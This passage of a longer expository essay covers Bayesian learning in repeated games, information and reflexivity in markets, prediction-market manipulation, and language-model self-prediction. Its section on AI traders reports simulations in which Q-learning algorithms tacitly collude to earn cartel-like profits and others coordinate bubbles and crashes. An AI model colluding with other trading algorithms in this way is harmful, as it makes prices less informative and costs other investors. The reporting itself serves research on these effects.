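Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the claim in their title holds under one condition. Their players repeat a game forever, and each knows her own payoffs. Each starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. A strategy gives the odds of every action after every possible history. Each player updates her prior by Bayes's rule and always chooses what is best for her given her current beliefs.

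The players' forecasts become accurate if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight, however small, to what the others really do. Since each player also chooses a best response to her forecasts, play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The weight can be tiny because a wrong theory of the rival keeps losing weight relative to the right one. Suppose Ben has two actions and Ann gives his true strategy a prior weight of *w*. The expected sum of her squared forecast errors over the whole game is then at most ln(1/*w*)/2. If *w* is 0.001, this is at most 3.45, so she should expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 345 rounds, however long they play.

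*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example that also applies to two shops that set a high or low price every week. A shop always earns more that week by charging the low price, but both shops do better if both prices are high. Suppose each owner believes that the other will charge the high price until some particular week, which may never come, or until she sees a price cut, and will then charge the low price forever. The best reply to any such belief is another plan of the same kind, so both owners' priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some probability to the other's actual plan. The shops end up charging high prices forever or low prices forever.

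Both outcomes are equilibria, and the owners' priors determine which one they reach. To predict the outcome, an observer needs to know what the owners expected of each other at the start, as well as the shops' costs and customers.

The grain of truth is also easy to lose. Suppose each owner adds one more possibility, that the other copies whatever price she saw last week. It may then be profitable to cut the price and later raise it again to see whether the other follows. Neither owner considered that plan possible, so the theorem no longer applies. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that if the game is long but eventually ends, Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not guarantee play close to an equilibrium.

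### A pattern the rival wants to break

A 1996 draft of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, by the economist John Nachbar, uses ordinary matching pennies, where Ann again wants the coins to match. Suppose each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. All three would be easy to learn.

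In round 1, Ann happens to show heads and Ben tails. Ann's credence that Ben always shows tails rises to 2/3, so she gives him a probability of 5/6 of showing tails in round 2 and shows tails to match him. Ben gives Ann a probability of 5/6 of showing heads and wants to differ, so he shows tails too, and Ann wins the round.

Ben has now seen one head and one tail, so the only hypothesis he has left is that Ann is flipping a fair coin. He no longer cares which side he shows, and he stays with tails. Ann has seen nothing but tails, so she shows tails too. She wins every round from then on, and after a thousand tails in a row, Ben still gives the next one a probability of 1/2. He cannot learn what she is doing because his prior gave zero probability to a player who responds to what she sees.

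Each player should abandon any pattern that the other can learn. Ben would do better if his prior also included players who copy his last coin. But he would then start switching sides, and Ann could keep up only if her prior included players who switch.

No prior covers every strategy Ben might use. For any method of forecasting his next coin, there is a strategy that shows heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Like the health agency, this strategy makes every forecast wrong by at least 1/2. The agency had its own reasons for acting that way, but Ben wins the round by doing so, because Ann shows whichever side she thinks is more likely.

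### Nachbar's conflict

In the published paper, Nachbar (1997) showed that the trouble is common. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough and they choose best responses, each picks a strategy that the other was certain she would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, restated the result as a conflict between three conditions on the strategies that players consider possible:

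- **Learnability:** if the rival uses any of these strategies, the player's forecasts become accurate.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or something very close to one, among the strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity:** if the set for one player contains a definite strategy, the set for the other contains versions of it with the actions relabelled, such as heads for tails. If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a definite strategy that the randomising could produce.

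In matching pennies, every definite strategy *s* that Ben thinks Ann might use has an "evil twin", the strategy that shows the opposite coin after every history. By diversity, Ann thinks that Ben might be using the twin. By learnability, if he were, she would come to predict him accurately and see that she would lose every round by continuing with *s*. A good strategy would switch at that point, so *s* is not a best response to her beliefs. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every definite strategy it could produce is one too. So no strategy that Ben thinks Ann might use is a best response to her beliefs.

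The three-strategy example violates consistency because each player has a simple theory of the other but plays a more complicated strategy herself. Nachbar compares such players to people who are each sure they are more sophisticated than the other.

The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players care little about the future, it covers every game in which neither has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. It does not apply to the two shops when their owners are impatient, because cutting the price is then best for them whatever they believe.

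Nachbar's result shows only that caution and good reasoning are not enough to ensure that learning succeeds. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the learnability condition is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal for their rivals, not every strategy they consider possible. With this weaker condition, rational learning can lead to equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games. This makes sense for coordination games, because a player who wants to coordinate has no reason to break a pattern that the other has learned.

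### When payoffs are slightly uncertain

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, suppose that neither player knows exactly how much the other values the prizes, and make no assumptions about the players' priors. Ann and Ben might be playing for ice cream and milk shakes. Each payoff differs from its value in ordinary matching pennies by a small random amount, drawn once before the first round.

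For players who care only about the current round, the argument is short:

1. Ben is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. If he thinks heads and tails equally likely from Ann, and winning with tails is worth 1.01 to him and winning with heads 1, he shows tails for certain.
2. His forecast of Ann depends on the history of play, and there are only finitely many possible histories by any given round. The chance that payoffs drawn from a continuous range make him exactly indifferent after any of them is zero.
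3. The same is true of Ann, so both always make a definite choice. If both forecasts were accurate, Ann would show the coin she expected from Ben, and Ben would show the opposite of the coin he expected from Ann. These can't both happen, so at least one forecast is bad in every round.

The general proof is longer because patient players could try more elaborate strategies. Foster and Young show that accurate forecasts would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again happens with probability zero. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any way of learning from past actions.

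Ben's forecast must come close to the odds that this particular Ann will use, given her tastes. A forecast of 1/2 could be the right average over all the people she might be, as in Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, but it would still fail if Ann herself is certain to show heads. Someone who learned her tastes and beliefs could predict her coin, but Ben cannot learn enough about them from her past coins.

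The result also depends on the players optimising exactly. A player who tossed a coin whenever the two sides were almost equally good would not fit step 1. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who optimise only approximately, and who replace their theory of the rival whenever it fails a test, can stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, each player assumes that the rival has fixed odds, estimates them from the rival's past choices and plays the best response. Someone who looked only at averages might not notice that the players were failing to predict each other. For example, Ann might start as if she had seen Ben show 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and Ben as if he had seen Ann show 2 heads and 1.5 tails.

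| Rounds | Ann | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | tails | Ann |
| 2–3 | tails | heads | Ben |
| 4–6 | heads | heads | Ann |
| 7–10 | heads | tails | Ben |
| 11–15 | tails | tails | Ann |

Each run is one round longer than the last. Over many rounds, the share of each pair of coins approaches a quarter, as in equilibrium, and both players' estimates approach 1/2. But someone who predicted that both players would repeat their last choices would be wrong only 43 times in the first 990 rounds. The players miss this pattern because each assumes the other's odds are fixed.

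### Beliefs that play never tests

Players whose forecasts are all accurate can still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose a baker is thinking of selling bread in a village that already has a bakery. If she stays away, she earns 0. If she enters, she earns 3 if the other baker shares the market and loses 2 if he starts a price war. She thinks the probability of a price war is 0.7, so she expects to lose 0.5 by entering and stays away. He would in fact share the market. Every year she correctly predicts that he will carry on as usual, but because she never enters, she never finds out that she is wrong about the price war.

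Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this kind of outcome a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, which are right about everything she observes but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. With two players, the observed behaviour is the same as in some Nash equilibrium. In the baker's case, that is an equilibrium in which her rival really would start a price war, so an outsider can't tell from the sales records whether her fear is justified.

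With three players, the behaviour itself may match no Nash equilibrium. In Greenberg's example, no known odds of punishment could deter both small countries from war. But both stay peaceful if each thinks that the superpower would punish it with probability 0.6, which is enough to deter it, as it was in the worst case with the urn. Their beliefs contradict each other, since the two probabilities cannot add up to 1.2, but while both stay peaceful they never see whom the superpower would punish, so they cannot find out which of them is wrong.

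More data of the same kind cannot settle such questions, because someone has to make the untried move. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent maximising her expected payoff may avoid that move forever if it could do permanent damage. They propose Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to her credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. The baker gives sharing a probability of 0.3, so she would enter about three times in ten, and a single entry would show her how the other baker responds. She would lose 2 if she was right to be afraid, but using this method to find out what the superpower would do would be reckless.

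### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Nachbar's theorem allows a set of strategies to be learnable and contain its own best responses if the set fails the test of diversity. The largest known such sets rely on an imaginary device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined it for programs that predict each other. These programs can't simply simulate each other, because each simulation would have to contain the other and neither would finish.

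A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program *M* output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", where *M* may consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.7, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

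- If 1 − *x* were above 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. The program would then never output 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* were below 0.7, the oracle would have to answer no every time. The program would then always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
- The only possibility left is that 1 − *x* is exactly 0.7, so the oracle answers yes 30% of the time.

The rebel Bob could make any probability he saw wrong. This program tries to do the same, but the oracle's random answers make the program's output random too, with exactly the probability at which the oracle may give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the requirement for every question at once.

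An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, then asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If several agents do this with the same oracle, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium, some oracle also produces it.

The selection problem therefore returns as a choice between oracles. In the bank game, an oracle that tells both depositors to wait is consistent, and so is one that tells both to withdraw. A third tells each to withdraw with probability 0.2, which leaves both depositors indifferent between waiting and withdrawing, so either answer is acceptable. Even if the depositors knew each other's full programs, they would not know what will happen unless they also knew which oracle they were consulting.

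Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Their set is every strategy that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. It includes all ordinary computable strategies as well as the best responses, so a prior over the set contains a grain of truth. Agents that use Thompson sampling approach equilibrium even if they do not know the rules of the game.

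The set of strategies fails Nachbar's diversity test because some of them rely on the oracle's random answers and have no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because a payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost never a number a program can compute.

Nobody can build such an oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to games with more than two actions and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. All the agents still have to share one oracle. If one depositor's oracle returned "wait" and the other's returned "withdraw", each would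 wrongly predict what the other does. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the agents in advance much of the agreement that learning was supposed to explain.

### When precedent settles the matter

People rarely share an oracle, so they often use their shared history to predict each other. In his 1969 book on convention, David Lewis gave the example of his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would get an engaged tone, and if both waited, nobody would ring. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. The opposite rule would have worked just as well, so nobody could have predicted the town's choice by analysing the telephone system, but anyone could have learned the rule by listening to calls for a week.

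That kind of evidence is reliable for two reasons. The person who placed the call should ring back if she thinks the other will wait with a probability above 1/2, so if nine people in ten follow the rule, her estimate can be far off without changing what she should do. People who follow the rule also add to the record that supports it. In matching pennies, a rival would exploit a player who had shown heads nine times in ten, and the pattern would end.

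A precedent is weaker when people's expectations are close to the point at which they would change their minds. Suppose 5% of depositors in towns like this one have withdrawn. In the bank game, waiting is then worth 105.5 and withdrawing 98, so a depositor who trusts the record waits. Now suppose the bank cuts its interest, so that two depositors who both wait receive 101 each instead of 110. On the same record, waiting is worth 96.95 and withdrawing is still worth 98. Both waiting remains an equilibrium, but only if each depositor thinks the probability that the other will withdraw is below about 0.024. A depositor who used the town's calm history to predict the next month would be relying on evidence from a game with different payoffs.

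Precedent can also fail when the payoffs are the same but the people are different. If a caller from Oberlin were cut off while talking to someone from a town with the opposite rule, both would ring back at the same time, each relying on good evidence about her own neighbours. Before relying on a precedent, a player therefore needs to know whether the other player has learned the same one and thinks it applies.

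A public announcement can replace a precedent all at once. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the country switched to the right. Decades of traffic records would have given the wrong prediction for that morning, but drivers could predict one another correctly because they had heard the government's announcement and knew that the others had too.

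## Market prices and the beliefs behind them

Traders can learn about one another's beliefs from a price, much as Swedish drivers learned what to expect of one another from a government announcement. Both are public, but a price can change with every trade. If a mining company's shares jump on a day without news, someone may have seen a promising geological survey, and other traders can respond to the jump without reading the survey. But if they can learn from the price, it is unclear why anyone would pay for the survey.

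### The cost of information

Suppose the survey costs $50 and the share price always reflects everything in it. Any trader could then save $50 by looking at the price instead of buying the survey. But if everyone did this, the price would no longer reflect the survey, and a single trader could profit by buying a copy. As with the health agency's forecasts, there is no stable answer.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed that some noise in the market removes the contradiction. In their model, traders choose between a safe asset, here cash that keeps its value, and a share that pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Traders can pay *c* for the survey, which reveals the signal *θ*, but no one can know *ε* in advance. The number of shares for sale per trader, *x*, also varies unpredictably, perhaps because some owners need money for a house. When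 the price rises, traders who haven't read the survey can't tell whether the survey is favorable or few owners are selling.

All traders have the same aversion to risk, *a*. If *a* is 0.001 per dollar, a trader would pay about $5 to avoid tossing a coin for $100. The equilibrium follows in five steps, where *σ*² stands for a variance:

1. An informed trader, who has read the survey, buys (*θ* − *P*)/(*aσ*²_ε) shares at a price of *P*. She buys less if she is more averse to risk or if *ε* is more uncertain.
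2. An uninformed trader uses the same formula, but replaces *θ* and *σ*²_ε with the mean and variance of *u* given the price. She has learned from experience how prices and payoffs go together.
3. When demand equals supply, the price rises in a straight line with *θ* − (*aσ*²_ε/*λ*)(*x* − *x̄*), where *λ* is the share of traders who are informed and *x̄* is the average supply. The price is therefore a blurred copy of the signal, and it becomes sharper as more traders read the survey.
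4. Let *s* be the share of the signal's variance that the price reveals. The payoff then has a variance of *σ*²_ε for an informed trader and *σ*²_ε + (1 − *s*)*σ*²_θ for an uninformed one. If *n* is *σ*²_θ/*σ*²_ε, the second variance is 1 + *n*(1 − *s*) times the first.
5. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the survey is worth buying if this ratio is above e^(2*ac*). Each extra buyer makes the price more revealing and lowers the ratio, so traders stop buying when the two are equal.

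In equilibrium, 1 + *n*(1 − *s*) = e^(2*ac*), so the share of the signal missing from the price is

1 − *s* = (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*.

With a cost of $50 and *a* = 0.001, *ac* is 0.05. If the signal and *ε* have equal variances, *n* is 1 and the missing share is e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, so the price carries about 89% of the signal.

The fraction of traders who buy the survey also depends on how much supply varies. The table uses a standard deviation of $10 a share for both *θ* and *ε*, and 10 shares per trader for supply.

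| Cost of the survey | Share of the signal in the price | Traders who buy the survey |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 70% |
| $50 | 89% | 29% |
| $100 | 78% | 19% |
| $200 | 51% | 10% |
| $300 | 18% | 5% |
| $350 | 0% | none |

As the survey's cost falls, the market price becomes more accurate until the cost reaches about $4.90. Below that, every trader buys the survey and the price carries 99% of the signal. That share stays the same even if the survey is free, because the supply still varies.

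If there were less noise, with the supply varying half as much, only 15% of traders would buy the $50 survey, and the price would still carry 89% of the signal. Less noise makes the price clearer, but a clearer price gives people less reason to buy the survey, and Grossman and Stiglitz show that the two effects cancel exactly. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the share of informed traders and the amount of trade do too. With no noise, even one informed trader in a million would make the price reveal everything, so the original contradiction returns for any survey that costs less than $347.

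A better survey makes the price a better forecast of the payoff, but it doesn't make the market easier to beat. If the signal accounted for four-fifths of the variance in the payoff instead of half, *n* would be 4 and the price would carry 97% of the signal. The uninformed trader's variance would still be 1.105 times the informed trader's, because that ratio depends only on *a* and *c*. A cheaper survey would make the market harder to beat.

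Some European trading venues hold auctions at intervals instead of trading continuously. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority found 99.9% of orders in these venues were pegged to prices set elsewhere. Such orders rely on prices that other traders have formed and add almost nothing to what prices reveal. Aldridge also cites a study of Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Price efficiency clearly improved for small and medium-sized companies but hardly changed for large ones. Faster traders gained more from the switch, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

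### Buying in order to sell

Grossman and Stiglitz's traders hold their shares until the company pays out. Many investors sell sooner, so they care about what the next buyer will pay, as in Keynes's newspaper competition. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, modelled a market of such traders. If a share pays out on day 3, its price on day 1 depends on traders' average forecast of what the average forecast of the payout will be on day 2.

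Your best guess today of what your best guess will be tomorrow is the guess you have now. This is not true of average guesses across a crowd, because tomorrow's buyers will not have seen what today's buyers know privately.

Suppose a share will pay 100 but a newspaper estimates 80. Each trader also has a private estimate three times as precise as the newspaper's, and the private estimates average 100. The traders' best estimates then average 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100, or 95, which is the price on day 2. On day 1, traders expect the next day's buyers to give the newspaper's estimate the same 0.25 weight, so the price is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 95, or 91.25. If there were ten rounds of trading before the payout, the first price would be about 81, although the average trader would still think the share was worth 95.

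Private estimates nine times as precise as the newspaper's would raise that first price only to about 87. Better private research helps, but each resale weakens its effect on the price. The example leaves out compensation for risk and what traders learn from the price itself. Allen and colleagues' model includes both, and its traders still give public information too much weight.

### Reflexivity

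In both models, the company's payout doesn't depend on what traders believe about it, but the investor George Soros argues that in reality it often does. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) describes thinking as having a cognitive function, to understand the world, and a manipulative function, to change it to one's advantage. Soros calls the result reflexivity, meaning that beliefs and events depend on each other. For example, telling someone "I love you" can change the listener's feelings, and the reply can change the speaker's.

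Suppose an airline can borrow more cheaply when its share price is high, and uses the money to open profitable routes. If its shares trade at *P*, they are worth 30 + 0.7*P*. The only price equal to the value it produces is 100. If the airline then wins a contract that adds 3 to the value of each share at any given price, the matching price rises to 110, because the feedback multiplies the initial gain by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. If the slope, here 0.7, were above 1 over part of the range, there could be several matching prices, as on the bank-run curve, and knowing the airline's routes and costs would not be enough to tell which one to expect.

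Researchers can test a claim like this by measuring the slope. As with election markets, they need an event that moves only the price, such as the airline joining a share index, which forces funds that track the index to buy its shares. If the airline's borrowing costs then fell and it opened more routes than similar airlines, the slope would be above zero.

Soros's general principle, that people's views influence events without determining them, is much looser and is compatible with any history of prices, whether calm, boom or crash. He concedes that nobody has rigorously analysed the feedback loops between views and events. He also says that understanding reflexivity helped him anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, but one investor's success is weak evidence for the theory because his other skills or luck could also explain it. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex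 world*, credits him with explaining reflexivity through a pair of feedback loops that connect the two functions. These loops can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the response function.

### A formula that traders used

In one of Soros's examples, investors who believe markets are efficient invest differently, and so change the markets. The best-known evidence for an effect of this kind concerns a formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price on a set date. The formula uses the share's price, the option's terms, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. If a share trades at 100, its volatility is 20% a year and interest is zero, the formula gives a value of 3.99 for the right to buy it for 100 in three months.

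The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year, and at first option prices there often differed widely from the formula's. Traders used calculated prices, including sheets that Black sold them, to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive. If the option above traded at 5, they could sell it and hold some of the shares to offset the risk. Sales like these push the price towards 3.99. Market prices moved closer to the formula's in the following years, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied this period, argued that the formula's use had helped to make it accurate.

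One can test the formula by working backwards from each option's price to the volatility that would produce it. If the formula holds, all options on the same share with the same end date imply the same volatility, whatever price they let the holder buy or sell at. Share index options came close to this before the crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a steep fall have implied a higher volatility than the rest. The formula did not change, so its earlier accuracy depended on what traders believed and did.

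The cause of the earlier improvement is harder to establish. Trading became cheaper over the same years, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumption of costless trading. MacKenzie's interviews with traders support his account, but there was no similar exchange to compare where traders lacked the formula. He also described the opposite effect, in which using a theory makes it less accurate. Portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the same theory, required funds to sell as prices fell. These sales may have deepened the 1987 crash, a sudden fall of a kind the formula assumes cannot happen.

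### Bets on a price that the bettor can move

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Research had suggested that manipulation does little harm to these markets. In a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator who pushes a contract's price away from its proper level gives informed traders more to gain, which can make the price more accurate. The manipulator plays a role like that of the noisy supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

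These manipulators can move the contract's price but not the event. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies people who can do both. In February 2026 the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push its price up.

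In their model, the dealer who sets Bitcoin's price can't tell whether a late buyer knows something or is trying to win a bet, so the dealer raises the price less after a late purchase. This makes Bitcoin easier to trade but its price less informative. The more often the dealer expects manipulation, the less the manipulator's purchases move the price, so she manipulates only some of the time. Ordinary buyers of the contract also lose. Their purchases are public and look like the manipulator's, so the dealer gives less weight to late Bitcoin purchases that favor their side of the bet, and they win less often than the odds they paid for imply.

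Polymarket's bets are small compared with the Bitcoin market. In a typical window, traders exchanged about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But after the bets launched, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the bet was still close to even. A price move caused by real news would have lasted, but within ten seconds after the window ended, the price reversed about a quarter of its late move in the close windows and a tenth in the others.

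Dai and colleagues also labeled the 10% of windows with the largest late order flow (about 1,600) as manipulated. When late orders in these windows went against a side that the market had given a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This is weaker evidence of intent, because large late orders can change a result whatever their purpose. Similarly, Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as manipulators by their profits, which were $8.2 million in these windows and roughly nothing in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows.

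A change in the rules provides a better test. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon set to cover the last 60 seconds, instead of a single reading. A push in the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as far. Most signs of manipulation then disappeared. By the same method, 921 accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated windows before the change and $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Ordinary order flow or late news would have continued under either rule.

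A better forecast of Bitcoin's price would not have protected ordinary bettors from these pushes, because the manipulator chose when to act after seeing how close the bet was. Past windows still provided useful evidence that the settlement rule was the problem.

### AI traders who know too much to compete

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that each trader is too small to affect the price. A few large traders with the same information have a reason to limit their buying, since every purchase reveals some of what they know.

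In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two AI traders that learn each asset's true value before they trade. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined total of their orders and some random ones. Suppose assets are worth 100 on average and one is worth 110. In the paper's model, two competing traders push its price two-thirds of the way to the true value, to 106.67. Two traders acting as a cartel push it only halfway, to 105, and each earns 12.5% more if the market maker responds to orders the same way in both cases.

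The traders used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. It usually picks the size with the best record and sometimes tries one at random. Neither algorithm had any information that the other existed. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each kind of market and stopped each simulation once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

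When there were few random orders, the algorithms earned about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a cartel. They traded cautiously while prices moved moderately. After a price moved too far, both traded aggressively for a round or two, which cut their profits, and then became cautious again. When Dou and colleagues stopped the algorithms from seeing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

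With many random orders, the algorithms also traded too cautiously, but by mistake. An aggressive order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the algorithm then stopped using that size. Like the baker who never entered the village market, it kept the false belief that the size was unprofitable because it had stopped testing it. It did correct its overestimates of other sizes, because it kept using those sizes until poor results lowered the estimates.

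In both cases, prices were less informative than under competition, even though the traders had perfect information and paid nothing for it. More accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate prices, because price accuracy also depends on whether the predictors compete. In these simulations, the extra profit was smaller when there were more traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The label matters for the law but doesn't change the effect on prices. A bigger doubt is whether real markets resemble the simulation. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. Firms do train trading algorithms in simulated markets, but rival firms would normally train theirs separately.

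Researchers have found similar problems with other kinds of trading algorithms. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that algorithms able to plan ahead learned to create price bubbles together and then sell at the same time, which caused crash-like falls in price. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Cont and Xiong in which learning algorithms acted as market makers, and the gap between their buying and selling prices stayed above the competitive level. All these results come from simulations, and Goldstein notes that data on real AI traders are hard to get.

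Prices could also become less accurate without any coordination if traders relied on the same model. Suppose 100 funds forecast a company's profit, each with a typical error of $10 million. If their errors are independent, the average forecast has a typical error of $1 million, but if all the funds use one model and the same data, they make the same forecast and the typical error stays at $10 million. Another fund using that model would think the price was about right and have no reason to trade against the error, so only a trader with different data or a different model would correct it.

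## AI systems that predict themselves and each other

Two investment funds that use the same forecasting model can predict each other's trades by running the model themselves. Depositors in a bank run can't predict each other this way, because nobody can copy a depositor, read her mind or question her repeatedly under identical conditions. Developers can do all of this to an AI system, and they also choose its training data.

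### Do language models know what they will say?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than an outside model can. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it to name an animal. They then trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the model that predicted itself was more accurate, but only on simple tasks.

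*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could pass this test by "self-simulation", working out internally which animal it would name and then reading off the second letter. A person can do the same by naming an animal under her breath, without knowing why that animal came to mind.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and predict themselves no better than this pattern would suggest. To account for similarity, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares each model with others that have nearly identical knowledge. The researchers asked models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assign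 to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the other models' probabilities.

Ordinary training can produce some self-prediction as a side effect. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with arbitrary words from a list of 50. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training, and allowed only the 50 words as replies. The model got better at this question too, because it had learned to connect each prompt with a word and could use that connection both to answer the prompt and to predict its answer.

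Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from common sense by training models to make choices using random preferences. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how much weight they gave each consideration. Models without this training could not guess the weights, and their answers correlated with the true ones at only 0.10 and −0.01. But a trained model could still report its weights accurately by recalling a fact about itself stored during training, without observing how it decides.

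Using separate conversations also keeps a model from seeing its forecast when it chooses. If it could see the forecast, it might choose the same option to be consistent. The forecast's accuracy would then reflect its influence on the choice rather than foresight, as with the hospital model whose low forecasts kept patients from treatment.

A model can also describe itself accurately from general information about AI models. If eleven other models refuse a certain kind of request, a model can expect to refuse it too, without any information specific to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses other models' behaviour as a baseline in a study of twelve models from six laboratories on nine public benchmarks. It concludes that models' self-descriptions are generic, and finds no sign that more capable models describe themselves better.

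In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate the probability that they would know the answer to a question. The estimates were informative but less well calibrated on new kinds of task. This result doesn't show that the models had special access to their own abilities, because an observer who knew how often other models got each question right could also have made a useful estimate.

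The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such access mixed. The clearest positive result is still Binder's, which concerns simple features of single answers from models trained to predict them. There is better reason to trust a record of a model's behaviour than the model's own forecast of how it will behave over a long task.

### Agents that act on a model of themselves

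An agent can also use a prediction of itself to decide what to do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

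Each agent has a single model that predicts the whole game, including the other player's moves, the rewards and the agent's own moves. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to the agent taking action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the total reward it predicts afterwards, which the agent estimates by having the model play out the next 15 rounds. The agent then takes action *a* with a probability proportional to

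*p*(*a*) × e^(*βQ*(*a*)).

*β* sets how strongly predicted rewards change the agent's habits, and the researchers used 0.01. Suppose the model predicts that the agent will cooperate half the time, and that defecting would earn 10 more over the coming rounds. The agent then defects with probability 0.525. If the researchers refitted the model to those games alone, it would predict defection with probability 0.525, and the agent would then defect with probability 0.55. In the experiments, each refit also used the games from all earlier phases, which makes the training more stable.

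The agents reach a predictive equilibrium when each agent's model is the best available fit to the games they produce by acting on their models. This is like a performatively stable model, except that there are several learners and each model changes the data through its owner's choices. If the models fit perfectly, refitting changes nothing, so e^(*βQ*) must be the same for every action that an agent sometimes takes, which means the agent's model predicts the same reward for each of those actions.

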